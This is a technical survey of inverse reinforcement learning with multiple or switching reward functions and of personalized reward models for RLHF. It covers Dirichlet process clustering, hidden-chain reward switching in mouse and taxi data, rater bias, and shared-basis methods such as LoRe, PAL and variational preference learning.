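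In a second test, four people played a version of the video game *Mario Bros* in different styles, three times each. The algorithm found five groups for the four players. Choi and Kim count one mistake, because the algorithm grouped one of the coin collector's games with the expert's. But it also split the enemy killer's three games into two groups, whose rewards differed mainly in how strongly they discouraged collecting coins. EM did worse even after 100 restarts, and found only three groups whether the limit was four or eight.

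### A shared prior without groups

A model can also avoid the question of how many groups there are by giving every demonstration its own reward function. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) do this in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, and assume that all these rewards come from one unknown population distribution. The model estimates that distribution from all the demonstrations and uses it as the prior for each one. The reward inferred from a short demonstration therefore depends heavily on the other demonstrations, while the reward inferred from a long one depends mostly on that demonstration itself.

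This model also uses a Dirichlet prior, but to describe how the values of a reward function vary. It treats a reward function as nonnegative values, one per state, that add up to one. It does not group demonstrations.

In one experiment, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf generated random decision problems, each with its own reward and a single 50-step demonstration. With 20 rewards, their model led to better policies than a model that assumed one common reward. As they added demonstrations with new rewards, their model's results improved, while the common-reward model's slowly got worse. They drew the rewards from the same kind of population distribution that their model assumes, which probably helped it.

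Choi and Kim object that Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's shared prior does not group demonstrations that probably have the same reward. If twenty people want exactly the same thing, grouping them pools all their data, whereas a shared prior pools it only to the extent that the model learns how alike they are. But if tastes vary smoothly, the groups are artificial. Choi and Kim's highway experiment contained exact types and Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's simulation did not, so each experiment favored its own method. Choi and Kim did not compare their method with the earlier model.

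### Reducing the computation

Every group needs its own policy, so a method that keeps opening groups can require a lot of computation. *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering* combines the seating rule with EM and reduces this computation in two ways. It takes one gradient step on each group's reward per round instead of solving the whole inverse problem. It also redraws each demonstration's membership from its type probabilities, which removes most groups that are very unlikely to contain any demonstrations.

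On a small grid with three reward functions, this method needed an average of 7 rounds to find the right number of groups, compared with 13 for Choi and Kim's. A round involves different work in each method, so these counts don't measure the time saved. The test also used one demonstration per reward function, so the correct grouping put each demonstration in its own group.

A harder test used 25 aggressive and 25 evasive drives from a robot simulator. The researchers expected two groups, but the algorithm found five, containing 21, 19, 5, 4 and 1 drives. The two large groups matched the two styles. The researchers attribute the other ten drives to the controller that generated them, which sometimes behaved inconsistently, and they consider it an advantage that the algorithm kept these drives separate. That seems reasonable if the aim is to learn the two main rewards, but someone who looked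 only at the number of groups would have counted five driving styles instead of two.

*Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends the approach to rewards that aren't weighted sums of known features. Its types share most of a neural network, and the algorithm adds a new final part whenever a demonstration starts a new type. Sampling all the parameters of a large network would be slow, so the method samples only the type memberships and trains the network by gradient steps. One version computes the probability of every type before drawing a type. The other proposes a type from the seating rule and accepts or rejects it, which makes each round faster but requires more rounds. The first version was more efficient overall.

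On three simulated benchmarks, both versions had lower losses than Choi and Kim's method and than EM with two, three or four types, especially where rewards depended on features in complicated ways. In another test, the researchers varied the true number of reward functions from one to six. Versions of their method with the number fixed at two or five did worse when that number was wrong, while the adaptive versions were less sensitive to the true number.

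The analyst still has to choose the concentration. In the same paper, values between 0.5 and 1 worked best, and higher values produced more types and larger losses. The 2017 method used a concentration of 3 and gave similar results with values up to 10. With α = 3 and 50 demonstrations, the seating rule alone would produce about nine groups on average, so much of the reduction to five in the robot test must have come from the data.

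### Why the count can be wrong

Miller and Harrison (2013), in *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components*, proved that a Dirichlet process with a fixed concentration does not settle on the true number of types. They distinguish components, the types in the population, from clusters, the groups into which the model sorts the data. If the population has t components, the probability that the model assigns to exactly t clusters does not approach 1 as the data grow.

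The theorem applies whenever only finitely many observations are possible and the model gives each a positive probability. Fixed-length demonstrations in a world with finitely many states and actions meet this condition, because a softmax gives every action a positive probability. The theorem therefore applies to Choi and Kim's model.

To see why, suppose there is one true type, so all n demonstrators share the same reward, and α = 1. Under the seating rule, they all sit together with probability 1/n. Exactly one sits alone and the rest sit together with probability 1/(n − 1), which is almost the same.

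The data can't rule out the loner either. Let p(x) be the probability of demonstration x under the shared reward, and m(x) its average probability over rewards drawn from the prior. When n is large, moving x into a group of its own multiplies the likelihood by about m(x)/p(x). This factor is small for a demonstration that fits the shared reward well, but large for an odd one. Since x occurs with frequency p(x), the average factor over the demonstrations is

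Σₓ p(x) × m(x)/p(x) = Σₓ m(x) = 1

The model therefore assigns about the same probability to all demonstrators being in one group as to all but one being in it, whether there are a hundred demonstrators or a million. So even when a single group is the correct answer, it can't get much more than half of the probability.

In Miller and Harrison's simulations with four components, the model typically found four large clusters and a few tiny ones. Analysts often delete the tiny ones, but when Miller and Harrison wrote, nobody had proved that doing so recovers the right number of components. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) later generalized their negative result.

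Learning the concentration parameter α from the data may help. In *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures*, Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues (2022) proved that giving α its own prior can make the estimated number of clusters converge to the true number, because the estimated α then shrinks toward zero. However, their general theorem requires that no observation could come from more than one component. Reward types don't meet this condition, because a softmax gives every demonstration some probability under every reward.

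The theorem also requires the model to describe each component exactly, and Ascolani and colleagues warn that even a small error will probably make the number of clusters grow without limit. This is probably the more serious problem with real people. Two raters who both like short replies will rarely like them to exactly the same degree, and with long enough records the model could put them in separate types. Putting a prior directly on the number of components gives the right count when the model is exactly correct, but Miller and Harrison raise a similar concern about this method.

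### Predicting without the count

Miller and Harrison think their theorem reflects analysts' misapplication of the Dirichlet process rather than a defect in it, since in many cases its estimate of the overall distribution of the data still converges to the truth at close to the best possible rate. A mixture with four large groups and three tiny ones can make nearly the same predictions as a mixture with only the four large ones.

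*Posterior concentration and adaptation of the mixing measure in Dirichlet process mixtures* (Ascolani, 2026) shows that when the data come from K components, the share of observations outside the K main clusters shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n. A hundred times as much data would therefore cut that share to roughly a tenth. But if the concentration parameter α is large enough, the number of clusters keeps growing in proportion to α log n. The data determine the large clusters, but the analyst's choice of α still affects the total count, even with unlimited data.

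Ascolani's proof assumes that all components have the same known shape and differ only in where they are centered. Rewards inferred from behavior don't meet that assumption, so the proof makes the same pattern plausible for reward types but doesn't establish it. The highway experiment is at least consistent with the pattern, because Choi and Kim's method had the lowest losses even though it sometimes found an extra group.

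Extra types can still do harm when data are scarce, as the larger losses at high concentrations in the 2021 experiments suggest. They also matter when someone uses the types for more than prediction. A developer who trained a chatbot for the worst-off type, as Chakraborty and colleagues propose, could end up designing it around a single careless rater.

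## Rewards that change within one person's behavior

Choi and Kim sort whole trajectories into groups, as do Babeş-Vroman and colleagues, so each trajectory has one reward function throughout. But a driver may take the highway to lunch and leave it when a toll comes into effect, and a thirsty mouse may run to water, drink, and then go home to rest. To describe such behavior, some researchers assign each type to a segment of a trajectory. One person can then have several types in turn, and the analyst has to estimate where each segment begins and ends as well as its reward.

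### Breaking a trip into subgoals

A single reward can fail to explain a round trip. Suppose someone walks from home to a shop and back, and rewards depend only on location. A high reward at either place would give this person a reason to go there but no reason to leave.

Michini and How (2012), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, handle such trips with subgoals. Each subgoal is a location with a positive reward, while every other location has a reward of zero. The model assigns every single action to a subgoal, and the probability of an action is a softmax of how useful it is for reaching that subgoal. The number of subgoals is open, because the prior is the same seating rule that Choi and Kim use for trajectories. Each round of inference has two steps:

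1. For each action, the algorithm draws a subgoal, with probability proportional to the seating rule's probability times the probability of this action under that subgoal.
2. For each group of actions, it draws a new location g for the subgoal, with probability proportional to P(g) ∏ᵢ π(aᵢ | sᵢ, g), where P(g) is the prior and the product runs over the group's actions. (The paper prints a sum here, but its independence assumption implies a product.)

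Michini and How limit subgoals to locations the demonstrator visited, so they can work out the best route to each one beforehand instead of solving a new planning problem in every round.

The method ignores the order of the actions. This discards useful information, because someone who was heading for the shop a moment ago is probably still heading there. According to Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, models of this kind often create redundant rewards and switch rapidly among them. They credit Amit Surana and Kunal Srivastava with addressing the problem in 2014 by combining a number of rewards that isn't fixed in advance with a chain that favors staying with the current one. But they add that the computation can be intractable even for moderately sized problems.

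### A hidden chain of rewards

Zhu and colleagues fix the number of rewards, K, and keep the chain. At each step, the person acts on one of the K reward functions. Before the next step, they keep it or switch to another, with probabilities that depend only on the current one. Let zₜ be the reward function at step t, Π(k) the probability of starting with reward k, and Λ(j, k) the probability of moving from reward j to reward k. The likelihood of the actions in one trajectory is

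Σ_z Π(z₁) π(a₁ | s₁, z₁) ∏ₜ₌₂ Λ(zₜ₋₁, zₜ) π(aₜ | sₜ, zₜ)

where π(a | s, z) is the softmax policy for reward z and the sum runs over all possible sequences of rewards. If the chance of staying is 1, nobody ever switches, and the formula becomes the mixture over whole trajectories. If the next reward doesn't depend on the current one at all, the order of the actions carries no information about the rewards.

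With three rewards and 500 steps, the sum has more than 10²³⁸ terms. Nobody has to add them up one by one, because it is enough to carry forward the probability of each reward given the actions so far. Suppose there are two rewards with equal starting odds and a 0.9 chance of staying. The first action has a probability of 0.8 under reward 1 and 0.3 under reward 2, so the probability that reward 1 is active becomes

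0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.73

The person may switch before the second action, which brings this probability closer to one half:

0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.1 ≈ 0.68

The second action has a probability of 0.2 under reward 1 and 0.7 under reward 2, which gives

0.68 × 0.2 / (0.68 × 0.2 + 0.32 × 0.7) ≈ 0.38

The answer would be 0.43 if the reward could not switch, because the first action would count fully. It would be 0.22 if a new reward were drawn for each action, because the first action would be irrelevant.

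Later actions are also evidence about which reward was active earlier. The second action had a 0.25 chance of occurring if reward 1 was active at the first step (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7), and a 0.65 chance if reward 2 was. This lowers the probability that reward 1 was active at the first step from 0.73 to 0.51.

The Baum–Welch algorithm is an EM algorithm whose E step runs these forward and backward passes over every trajectory. In the M step, Π(k) becomes the probability of reward k at the first time step, averaged over trajectories. Λ(j, k) becomes the expected number of transitions from j to k, divided by the expected number of transitions from j, including those that stay at j. The algorithm then refits each reward to the weighted actions, as EM for whole trajectories does.

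That last part is usually slow, and *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025) describes such models as often very challenging to fit. Zhu and colleagues' method, hierarchical inverse Q-learning, uses a shortcut. Under a softmax policy, the difference in value between two actions equals the difference between their log probabilities. The method estimates those probabilities from the data, then solves a set of linear equations for the rewards.

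### Switches that depend on place

In the basic chain, the chance of switching is the same everywhere. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions* (Nguyen, Low and Jaillet, 2015) lets it depend on the person's surroundings. The paper addresses a question from the early literature on inverse reinforcement learning, which is whether an analyst can find rewards that explain someone's behavior in particular regions when no single reward explains all of it. Its likelihood replaces Λ(zₜ₋₁, zₜ) with a softmax of features of the current state, such as whether there is a barrier in the way. The example of the driver's toll comes from this paper.

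Because the switching rule uses features, it can predict switching in places nobody visited. In a simulated grid, travelers who met a barrier had a 27 percent chance of giving up and turning back. Nguyen and colleagues removed every trajectory that passed one of the barriers, and the method still accurately estimated the chance of switching at that barrier.

They also applied the method to GPS traces from 59 Singapore taxis with the same origin and destination. They used two rewards because, when they tried three, two of them came out similar. One reward favored the direct route and the other favored a detour. Drivers following the direct-route reward rarely switched, whereas drivers following the detour reward tended to keep it at low speeds and switch at high speeds. When they allowed only one reward per trip, both rewards favored the direct route and the fit was worse. Some of that gap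 is expected because the version without switching is a special case of the full model, and the score covers all 59 trips, including those used for fitting.

### Mice in a maze

Zhu and colleagues tested hierarchical inverse Q-learning on two groups of ten mice, which had explored a maze of 127 locations in the dark for seven hours. Only one group was short of water. In both groups, the Bayesian information criterion favored two rewards. The thirsty mice had one reward that led them straight to the water and another that led them back to the entrance. In the other group, a reward for wandering the maze replaced the one for water. This difference is good evidence that the rewards reflect something real, because the algorithm had no information about which mice were thirsty.

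With two or more rewards, the method predicted held-out trajectories better than dynamic inverse reinforcement learning, an earlier method in which the reward changes smoothly. Zhu and colleagues conclude that motives probably change in steps. But the two methods also estimate rewards differently. In a simulation, the new method did better even when both had a single reward, with no switching, so part of its advantage in the maze may not come from modeling change in steps.

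In another experiment, nine mice chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water. After a mouse had learned which one, the researchers swapped them. Models with several rewards predicted the choices much better than a model with one. Either two or three rewards met the selection criterion, and the researchers chose three because the result made biological sense. Under one of the three, the mice stayed with a spout that had just given water and left one that hadn't. They chose correctly 86 percent of the time under that reward, and 64 and 56 percent under the other two.

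In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) returned to the thirsty mice in the maze. They used 238 trajectories of 500 steps each, whereas earlier studies had used short, similar stretches of about 20 steps. They let the chance of switching rewards depend on location, as Nguyen and colleagues had, and let each reward depend on the mouse's previous location as well as its current one. Both changes improved predictions on held-out data. Three rewards fitted best, which they named water, home and explore.

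Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, replace the chain with a small neural network that keeps a running summary of the trajectory. The chance of switching can then depend on something that builds up, such as frustration after repeated obstacles. They also applied the method to recordings of human-controlled robot arms and found segments they could label as approaching, grasping, carrying and idling.

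| Data | Rewards used | Why that number |
|---|---|---|
| Thirsty mice, 200 short trajectories (Zhu and colleagues) | 2 | Best value of the criterion |
| Mice with enough water, 207 short trajectories (Zhu and colleagues) | 2 | Best value of the criterion |
| Two spouts, 64 sessions (Zhu and colleagues) | 3 | Criterion allowed 2 or 3 |
| Thirsty mice, 238 long trajectories (Ke and colleagues) | 3 | Best fit among 2 to 5 |
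| The same 238 trajectories (Sheng and colleagues) | 3 | Two evident goals plus exploring, and the same number as the 2025 study; fit still rising at 6 |
| Robot arms (Sheng and colleagues) | 4 | Easy to interpret; fit still rising at 6 |

Researchers inferred two rewards for thirsty mice in one study and three for the same mice in others, so the number depends on the model and on how they divided the recordings.

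Sheng and colleagues report the best fit on the maze, with an average log-likelihood of −0.65 per action on held-out data, compared with −0.73 for the method of Ke and colleagues (typical probabilities of about 52 and 48 percent). However, Sheng and colleagues' network receives each action as input before it assigns probabilities to the rewards for that step. Suppose a mouse turns left or right at random, and the model has one reward that makes left turns 90 percent likely and another that makes right turns 90 percent likely. The network can select the reward that matches each turn after receiving it, so the model gives every turn a probability of 90 percent, even though the turns cannot be predicted better than chance. The two scores are therefore not comparable, and the steady improvement with more rewards is weak evidence that the extra rewards are real.

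Inferred rewards can also be checked against brain recordings, which doesn't depend on predicting behavior. Ke and colleagues also used an earlier dataset on mice wandering around an empty arena, which includes recordings of their dopamine levels. Two of the inferred rewards correlated with dopamine fluctuations during the corresponding stretches of behavior, at 0.40 and 0.48.

*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) gives the features of a situation reward weights that vary over time, whereas some other recent work assumes sudden switches. Its experiments include mice in a maze and mice moving freely.

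### Tired and distressed raters

Raters can change during a session too. Suppose a rater starts by choosing detailed, accurate replies but after three hours picks whichever reply is quicker to read. A model with one type per rater would place this person between a type that prefers detail and one that prefers brevity. A model that sorted each hour's work separately could count the same person as two people. Mood and the order of the comparisons could have similar effects, since a mediocre reply may look better after several bad ones.

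Like the panel likelihood, the chain model also applies to comparisons, but the developer needs to know the order of each rater's votes as well as who cast them. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), datasets often include timestamps but usually have no direct measure of the rater's condition.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are mainly concerned with distress. Some raters read about abuse, violence or self-harm for long hours, with low pay and little support. They suggest that such raters may come to prefer replies that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. If a fraction f of the votes comes from raters in this state, and the state raises the probability of choosing a validating reply by δ, the overall probability is

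p = p₀ + fδ

where p₀ is the probability without distress. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even split becomes 53 to 47. Collecting more votes under the same conditions doesn't remove this shift, whereas independent errors in both directions would tend to cancel.

In the Bradley–Terry model, a 53 percent chance corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.12. Training can magnify this difference. In theory, full training multiplies the chatbot's odds of writing the validating reply instead of the other by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With λ = 0.1, the odds would more than triple.

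These values of f and δ are illustrations, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk haven't measured either. The evidence they cite of psychological strain comes mostly from content moderation and safety labeling, and little of it from people who compare chatbot replies. Their paper is a plan for an audit, with five predictions. One is that a rater's preference for validation grows with exposure to disturbing content, but testing this requires companies' private data. The other four concern chatbots' replies. For instance, the validating style should be strongest when users write about trauma or loneliness and weakest when they ask neutral factual questions.

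They have also designed a pilot study but have not run it. It would collect five replies to each of 200 prompts from three versions of Tulu 3 8B, an open language model, saved at successive stages of training. It is meant to check whether the proposed measures of style are reliable. It can't show that distress changed anyone's votes. Its link to human raters is especially indirect because GPT-4o rated the new comparisons used in Tulu's preference training.

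### What else could look like a switch

An apparent change of reward may come from a variable that the analyst left out of the state. In the maze, the mice could get water only once every 90 seconds, so the port was worth little to a mouse that had just drunk. If the state includes only the current location, the model can account for leaving the port only as a change of motive. When Ke and colleagues made the reward depend on the previous location as well, the many rapid switches found with simpler versions disappeared. Rewards that depended on three or four locations predicted behavior better still, although they divided the trajectories in nearly the same way. At least some of the earlier switches were therefore artifacts of the simpler models, but the three broad motives still appeared after location history was added.

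Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, infer a single reward that depends on history, using a reward machine that tracks the stages of a task. Reaching the office could then be worth more to someone who has already picked up coffee, without any change in what the person wants. *Implications of hierarchical Markov models of behavior* (2026) makes the related point that when an animal's next action depends on its last one, reinforcement learning can describe the animal only if the state includes past actions.

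A changed belief can have the same effect. The driver who leaves the highway may have wanted a quick, cheap trip all along and only then found out about the toll. Nguyen and colleagues argue that their problem can't be reduced to one with a single reward, because a driver often can't know about such conditions in advance and so can't plan for them. But a driver with a single reward could make a new plan on seeing the toll.

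Learning could also explain an apparent change of goal, particularly in the experiment with two spouts. Zhu and colleagues included the last three choices and their outcomes in the state. If a mouse's expectations depended on a longer history, it could seem to have changed its goal when it was still learning which spout gave rewards.

One way to tell these explanations apart is to look for planning. In the models of Zhu and Nguyen and their colleagues, people act on each reward as if it would last forever. A driver whose single reward depends on history can plan ahead, for example by choosing a route that passes a restaurant because they expect to be hungry later.

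The reason a rater's votes change affects which votes a developer should trust. If the rater has learned to spot invented citations, the later votes are better evidence of what that rater wanted from the start, but if the rater is exhausted, the earlier votes are. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that their hypothesis would be weaker if the drift in votes disappeared after accounting for changes in topics, instructions and the chatbot itself. Asking raters to repeat earlier comparisons would hold the replies constant, but it wouldn't distinguish fatigue from learning. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest doing that with controlled experiments that compare ratings under neutral and stressful conditions, which would need ethical review because they could harm the raters.

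## Describing each rater as a mix of shared reward functions

A rater who mildly prefers short replies doesn't belong with raters who always pick them or with raters who always avoid them. An analyst could add a type for mild preferences, but five degrees of liking for each of three qualities, such as brevity, warmth and caution, would produce 125 types, most with very little data. The analyst could instead describe each rater with three numbers, one for each quality.

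The main argument for treating tastes as continuous is that if people differ mostly by degree, along a few dimensions that many of them share, everyone's data can help estimate those dimensions. Placing a new rater on them then takes only a few answers. Recommender systems make the same assumption when they use a handful of ratings to predict which films someone will like.

### Weights on a shared basis

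Let R₁ to R_K be the reward functions in the shared basis. Rater i's reward for reply y to prompt x is

rᵢ(x, y) = Σₖ wᵢₖ Rₖ(x, y)

where the weights wᵢₖ belong to the rater. The Bradley–Terry formula applies as before.

A discrete type is the special case where each rater has a weight of 1 on one function and 0 on all the others. Weights differ from type probabilities, even when both add up to 1. Suppose R₁ scores a short reply 2.2 higher than a long one, and R₂ scores it 2.2 lower. A rater with type probabilities of one half picks the short reply either 90 percent or 10 percent of the time, and the analyst doesn't know which. A rater with weights of one half values the replies equally and picks each equally often. More answers would show which type the first rater is, but they would only confirm that the second rater is indifferent.

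The weights add few parameters. Suppose there are 1,000 raters, and each reward function is a weighted sum of 4,096 features:

| Model | Numbers to estimate |
|---|---|
| One reward function for everyone | 4,096 |
| Five types | 20,484 |
| Shared basis of five functions | 25,480 |
| A separate reward function for each rater | 4,096,000 |

With the basis already known, a new rater adds five unknown numbers instead of 4,096.

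### LoRe and its correction

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, start from an existing reward model and replace only its last layer. That layer normally turns 4,096 features into one score, and theirs turns them into K scores. Each rater's weights must be nonnegative and add up to one. The method finds the functions and weights together by minimizing

Σᵢ (1/nᵢ) Σⱼ log(1 + exp(−Σₖ wᵢₖ Dᵢⱼₖ))

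Here nᵢ is the number of comparisons from rater i, and Dᵢⱼₖ is how much higher Rₖ scores the preferred reply than the rejected one in comparison j. Dividing by nᵢ gives every rater equal influence. For a new rater, the method keeps the reward functions fixed and minimizes the same loss over that rater's weights.

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on three groups of new raters. They simulated 1,000 raters by mixing ten existing reward models and gave LoRe 9 answers from each. This setup suits LoRe, which assumes such mixtures. They also used 50 answers from each of 20 real workers who had compared summaries of Reddit posts in the TL;DR dataset, and about 4 answers from each of 643 participants in PRISM.

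The accuracies that Bose and colleagues published are invalid because of a bug in the data preparation. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) report the bug in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, citing private correspondence with Bose and colleagues. The released code stored each preferred reply as plain text and each rejected reply as a Python list, so a model could identify the rejected reply by its brackets and quotation marks, in the test data as well as the training data. When Eldagla and colleagues fixed the formatting, accuracy on held-out comparisons fell from about 98 percent to about 59 percent, no better than the original reward model. Bose and colleagues had run rival methods on the same embeddings, so their comparisons between methods are in doubt too.

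The bug removes evidence for LoRe but doesn't show that a shared basis is a bad idea. However, the corrected method overfitted. On 200 raters from Community Alignment, it got 99.5 percent of the training comparisons right but only 61 percent of new ones, about three points below the original reward model. Eldagla and colleagues' version, which penalizes large rewards, beat the original model by three points, but none of that gain came from the personal part of each rater's weights.

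### Reward factorization

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) allows weights to be positive or negative. It also addresses a difficulty in fitting the weights and reward functions jointly. Because the reward multiplies these two unknowns, the fit can get stuck after a poor random start, as EM can.

Their method begins with a table with a row for each rater and a column for each pair of replies. An entry is 1 if the rater picked the first reply and 0 otherwise. Singular value decomposition, a standard linear algebra technique, approximates this table as a sum of a few patterns. Each pattern is a list of numbers for the raters multiplied by a list for the pairs. If half the raters always pick the short reply and half always pick the long one, a single pattern captures the split, with positive numbers for one half and negative numbers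 for the other. The method uses these lists as starting values for the weights and the functions, then refines both by maximum likelihood, with a penalty on large weights. Without the decomposition, results varied much more between training runs.

This starting point requires many raters to judge the same pairs. PRISM's participants rarely did, so Shenfeld and colleagues used language models to add 50 simulated judgments for each prompt.

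Once the functions are known, finding a new rater's weights is an ordinary logistic regression, which doesn't get stuck. The method also chooses which questions to ask. If X is the vector of differences between two replies on the K functions, it looks for the pair with the largest

√(Xᵀ H⁻¹ X), where H = Σₛ pₛ(1 − pₛ) Xₛ Xₛᵀ + βI

The sum runs over the questions the rater has already answered, pₛ is the predicted probability that the rater picks the first reply in question s, and β is the strength of the penalty. H measures how much those questions revealed about each direction of taste. For example, after ten questions about length and none about tone, the next question will be about tone. In a simulation, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

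Shenfeld and colleagues also recruited 28 volunteers. Each made 15 comparisons, from which the method estimated their weights on reward functions learned from simulated raters. Each then made 15 more, choosing between GPT-4o's ordinary reply and a version adapted to those weights. The volunteers preferred the adapted version 67 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval, 57 to 77 percent). The result is encouraging, but the adapted replies might have been better for almost anyone. Showing each volunteer some replies adapted to another volunteer's weights would have tested that.

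### Personal changes inside the model

The methods above personalize only how a model combines its final scores. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, let raters differ inside the reward model. Low-rank adaptation is a cheap way to fine-tune a large model, in which developers leave a big matrix of parameters unchanged and add the product of two thin ones. Here rater i's matrix is

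Θᵢ = Θ₀ + B Wᵢ

Θ₀ is the starting matrix, B has k columns and is shared by all raters, and Wᵢ has k rows and is specific to rater i. If Wᵢ has one column, it is a list of k weights, as in a shared basis. With 4,096 columns and k = 8, Wᵢ has 32,768 entries.

The paper's bound on the comparisons needed from each rater has one term for learning B and another for learning Wᵢ. Recruiting more raters shrinks the first term but not the second, so the method suits raters who each supply a lot of data. If k shared directions don't capture all the differences between raters, there is also an error that more data can't remove. The experiment used the five TL;DR workers with the most comparisons. With the language model Llama-3 8B, the method's accuracy was 74.65 percent, compared with 73.25 percent for the best rival method. With GPT-J 6B, the figures were 66.93 and 66.13 percent.

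### Ideal points

*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) adapts an older idea from psychology by giving each rater an ideal point in a space of possible replies. The rater prefers whichever reply is closer to that point. This works well when someone likes a moderate amount of something, such as 200 words rather than 20 or 2,000, whereas a weight on length alone would always favor one extreme. Each rater's ideal point is a weighted average of K prototype points, again with nonnegative weights that add up to one.

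Ideal points are closer to a shared basis than they look. Suppose the model measures distance directly on a reply's features v, and let a be the rater's ideal point and pₖ the prototypes. The reward is

−‖v − a‖² = −‖v‖² + 2a·v − ‖a‖²

The last term is the same for every reply, so it cancels in comparisons. Since a = Σₖ wₖpₖ and the weights add up to one, the rest equals

Σₖ wₖ (2pₖ·v − ‖v‖²)

which is a weighted sum of K shared reward functions. One version of PAL passes the features and the ideal point through a neural network before measuring distance, and this generally breaks the equivalence. In another version the ideal point depends on the prompt, and Bose and colleagues point out that this one is a special case of a shared basis.

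### Reading a rater's answers with a network

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, use a neural network to work out what a rater wants. The network, called an encoder, reads several of the rater's comparisons and outputs a normal distribution q over a vector z that describes the rater. A second network scores replies given z. If the rater preferred reply a to reply b, training maximizes

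E_q[log σ(r(a, z) − r(b, z))] − KL(q ‖ p)

The first term measures how well the model predicts the choice. The second measures how far q is from a fixed prior distribution p, which discourages the encoder from inferring too much from a few answers. The second network can combine z with a reply in any way, so it can represent differences that a weighted sum of a few functions can't. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) modifies this network so that z has more influence when the rater's answers give a clear signal.

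A new rater's answers need only one pass through the encoder, with no further fitting, but the encoder may make poor use of additional answers. Shenfeld and colleagues compared the methods on simulated raters after 5, 10 and 20 answers. Variational preference learning scored 78, 80 and 80 percent, their own method scored 77, 83 and 85 percent, and PAL scored 56, 59 and 61 percent. Each simulated rater had two traits from a list of seven opposed pairs, such as concise or verbose, a setup that suits a weighted sum with signed weights.

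In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) train a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict a person's choice between two replies from that person's earlier comparisons. They use no separate encoder. They prove that a simplified transformer, with one layer of linear attention, can mispredict new people's choices even with unlimited answers. This network summarizes a person by the average of zX, where X is the difference in features between two replies and z is 1 or −1 depending on the choice. It then applies a fixed linear map to the average.

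If a single feature's difference is always 1 or −1, the average for a person with weight θ on that feature is tanh(θ/2), which is 0.46 when θ is 1 and 0.96 when θ is 4. No fixed multiplier turns both averages into the right weights. The theorem covers only the simplified transformer, although the paper describes adaptation from choices alone as impossible even for expressive transformers. Logistic regression on the same unlimited answers would recover θ.

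They address this by also recording response times, because people tend to decide faster when one option is much better. In the model of decision-making they use, the average choice divided by the average time is exactly twice the difference in reward, which a linear map can handle. But the theory again requires groups of raters with the same reward function, because these averages are estimated from several such people answering the same question. With chatbots, response times would also depend on how long the replies take to read.

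### Simulated and real raters

The table compares the experiments. A dash means that the result doesn't come from fitting new raters.

| Method | Raters | Answers per new rater | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | Simulated; real TL;DR workers; real PRISM participants | 9; 50; about 4 | Published accuracies unreliable |
| Reward factorization | Simulated | 5; 10; 20 | 77; 83; 85% |
| Reward factorization | 28 real volunteers | 15 | 67% preferred adapted replies |
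| Shared low-rank adaptation | 5 real TL;DR workers | – | 74.7%, against 73.3% for best rival |
| PAL | Real image choices with simulated color tastes | – | 95.2%, against 75.4% pooled |
| PAL | Real TL;DR workers | 0 | 59.2% with one prototype, 59.5% with five |
| Variational preference learning | 2 simulated raters | 2 to 8 | 74.8%, against 49.8% pooled |
| Variational preference learning | 4 simulated raters | 2 to 8 | 61.5%, against 53.5% pooled |
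| In-context adaptation | 42 real people choosing food | 16 | 70.5% with response times, 63.1% without |

The largest gains over pooling come from differences that researchers built into the data. Poddar and colleagues removed every pair on which their simulated raters all agreed. With two raters, this left only pairs on which they made opposite choices, so no pooled model could be much more than 50 percent accurate.

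On real TL;DR workers, PAL's accuracy barely improved with extra prototypes. PAL gave the new workers in the table the average ideal point, so their row doesn't test personalization. But accuracy was also between 59 and 60 percent with one, five or ten prototypes for workers whose own answers PAL had used in training. Chen and colleagues suspect the data is the reason. The workers followed a strict rubric, and the researchers who collected the comparisons kept only workers who agreed with them often enough, so the result doesn't show much about how much unfiltered raters would differ.

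The food experiment is also weaker evidence about personal taste than it seems. Each option offered a 50% chance of each of two foods, and the model's inputs were the participant's own earlier ratings of those foods. These inputs already described what each person liked, so the model had to learn only how people turned their ratings into choices. The "new" person was a small group of participants treated as one type.

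### What the weights mean

It is tempting to give each function a name and read a rater's weights as a profile. Suppose a fitted model has a brevity function b and a warmth function h, and a rater has weights of 2 and 1. Now replace the two functions with their sum and their difference, and change the weights to 1.5 and 0.5. Every reply keeps the same reward, because

1.5(b + h) + 0.5(b − h) = 2b + h

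In general, let the columns of a matrix V be the K reward functions. For any invertible K × K matrix M,

(VM)(M⁻¹w) = Vw

If the weights can take any values, the comparisons can't favor V over VM, however many there are.

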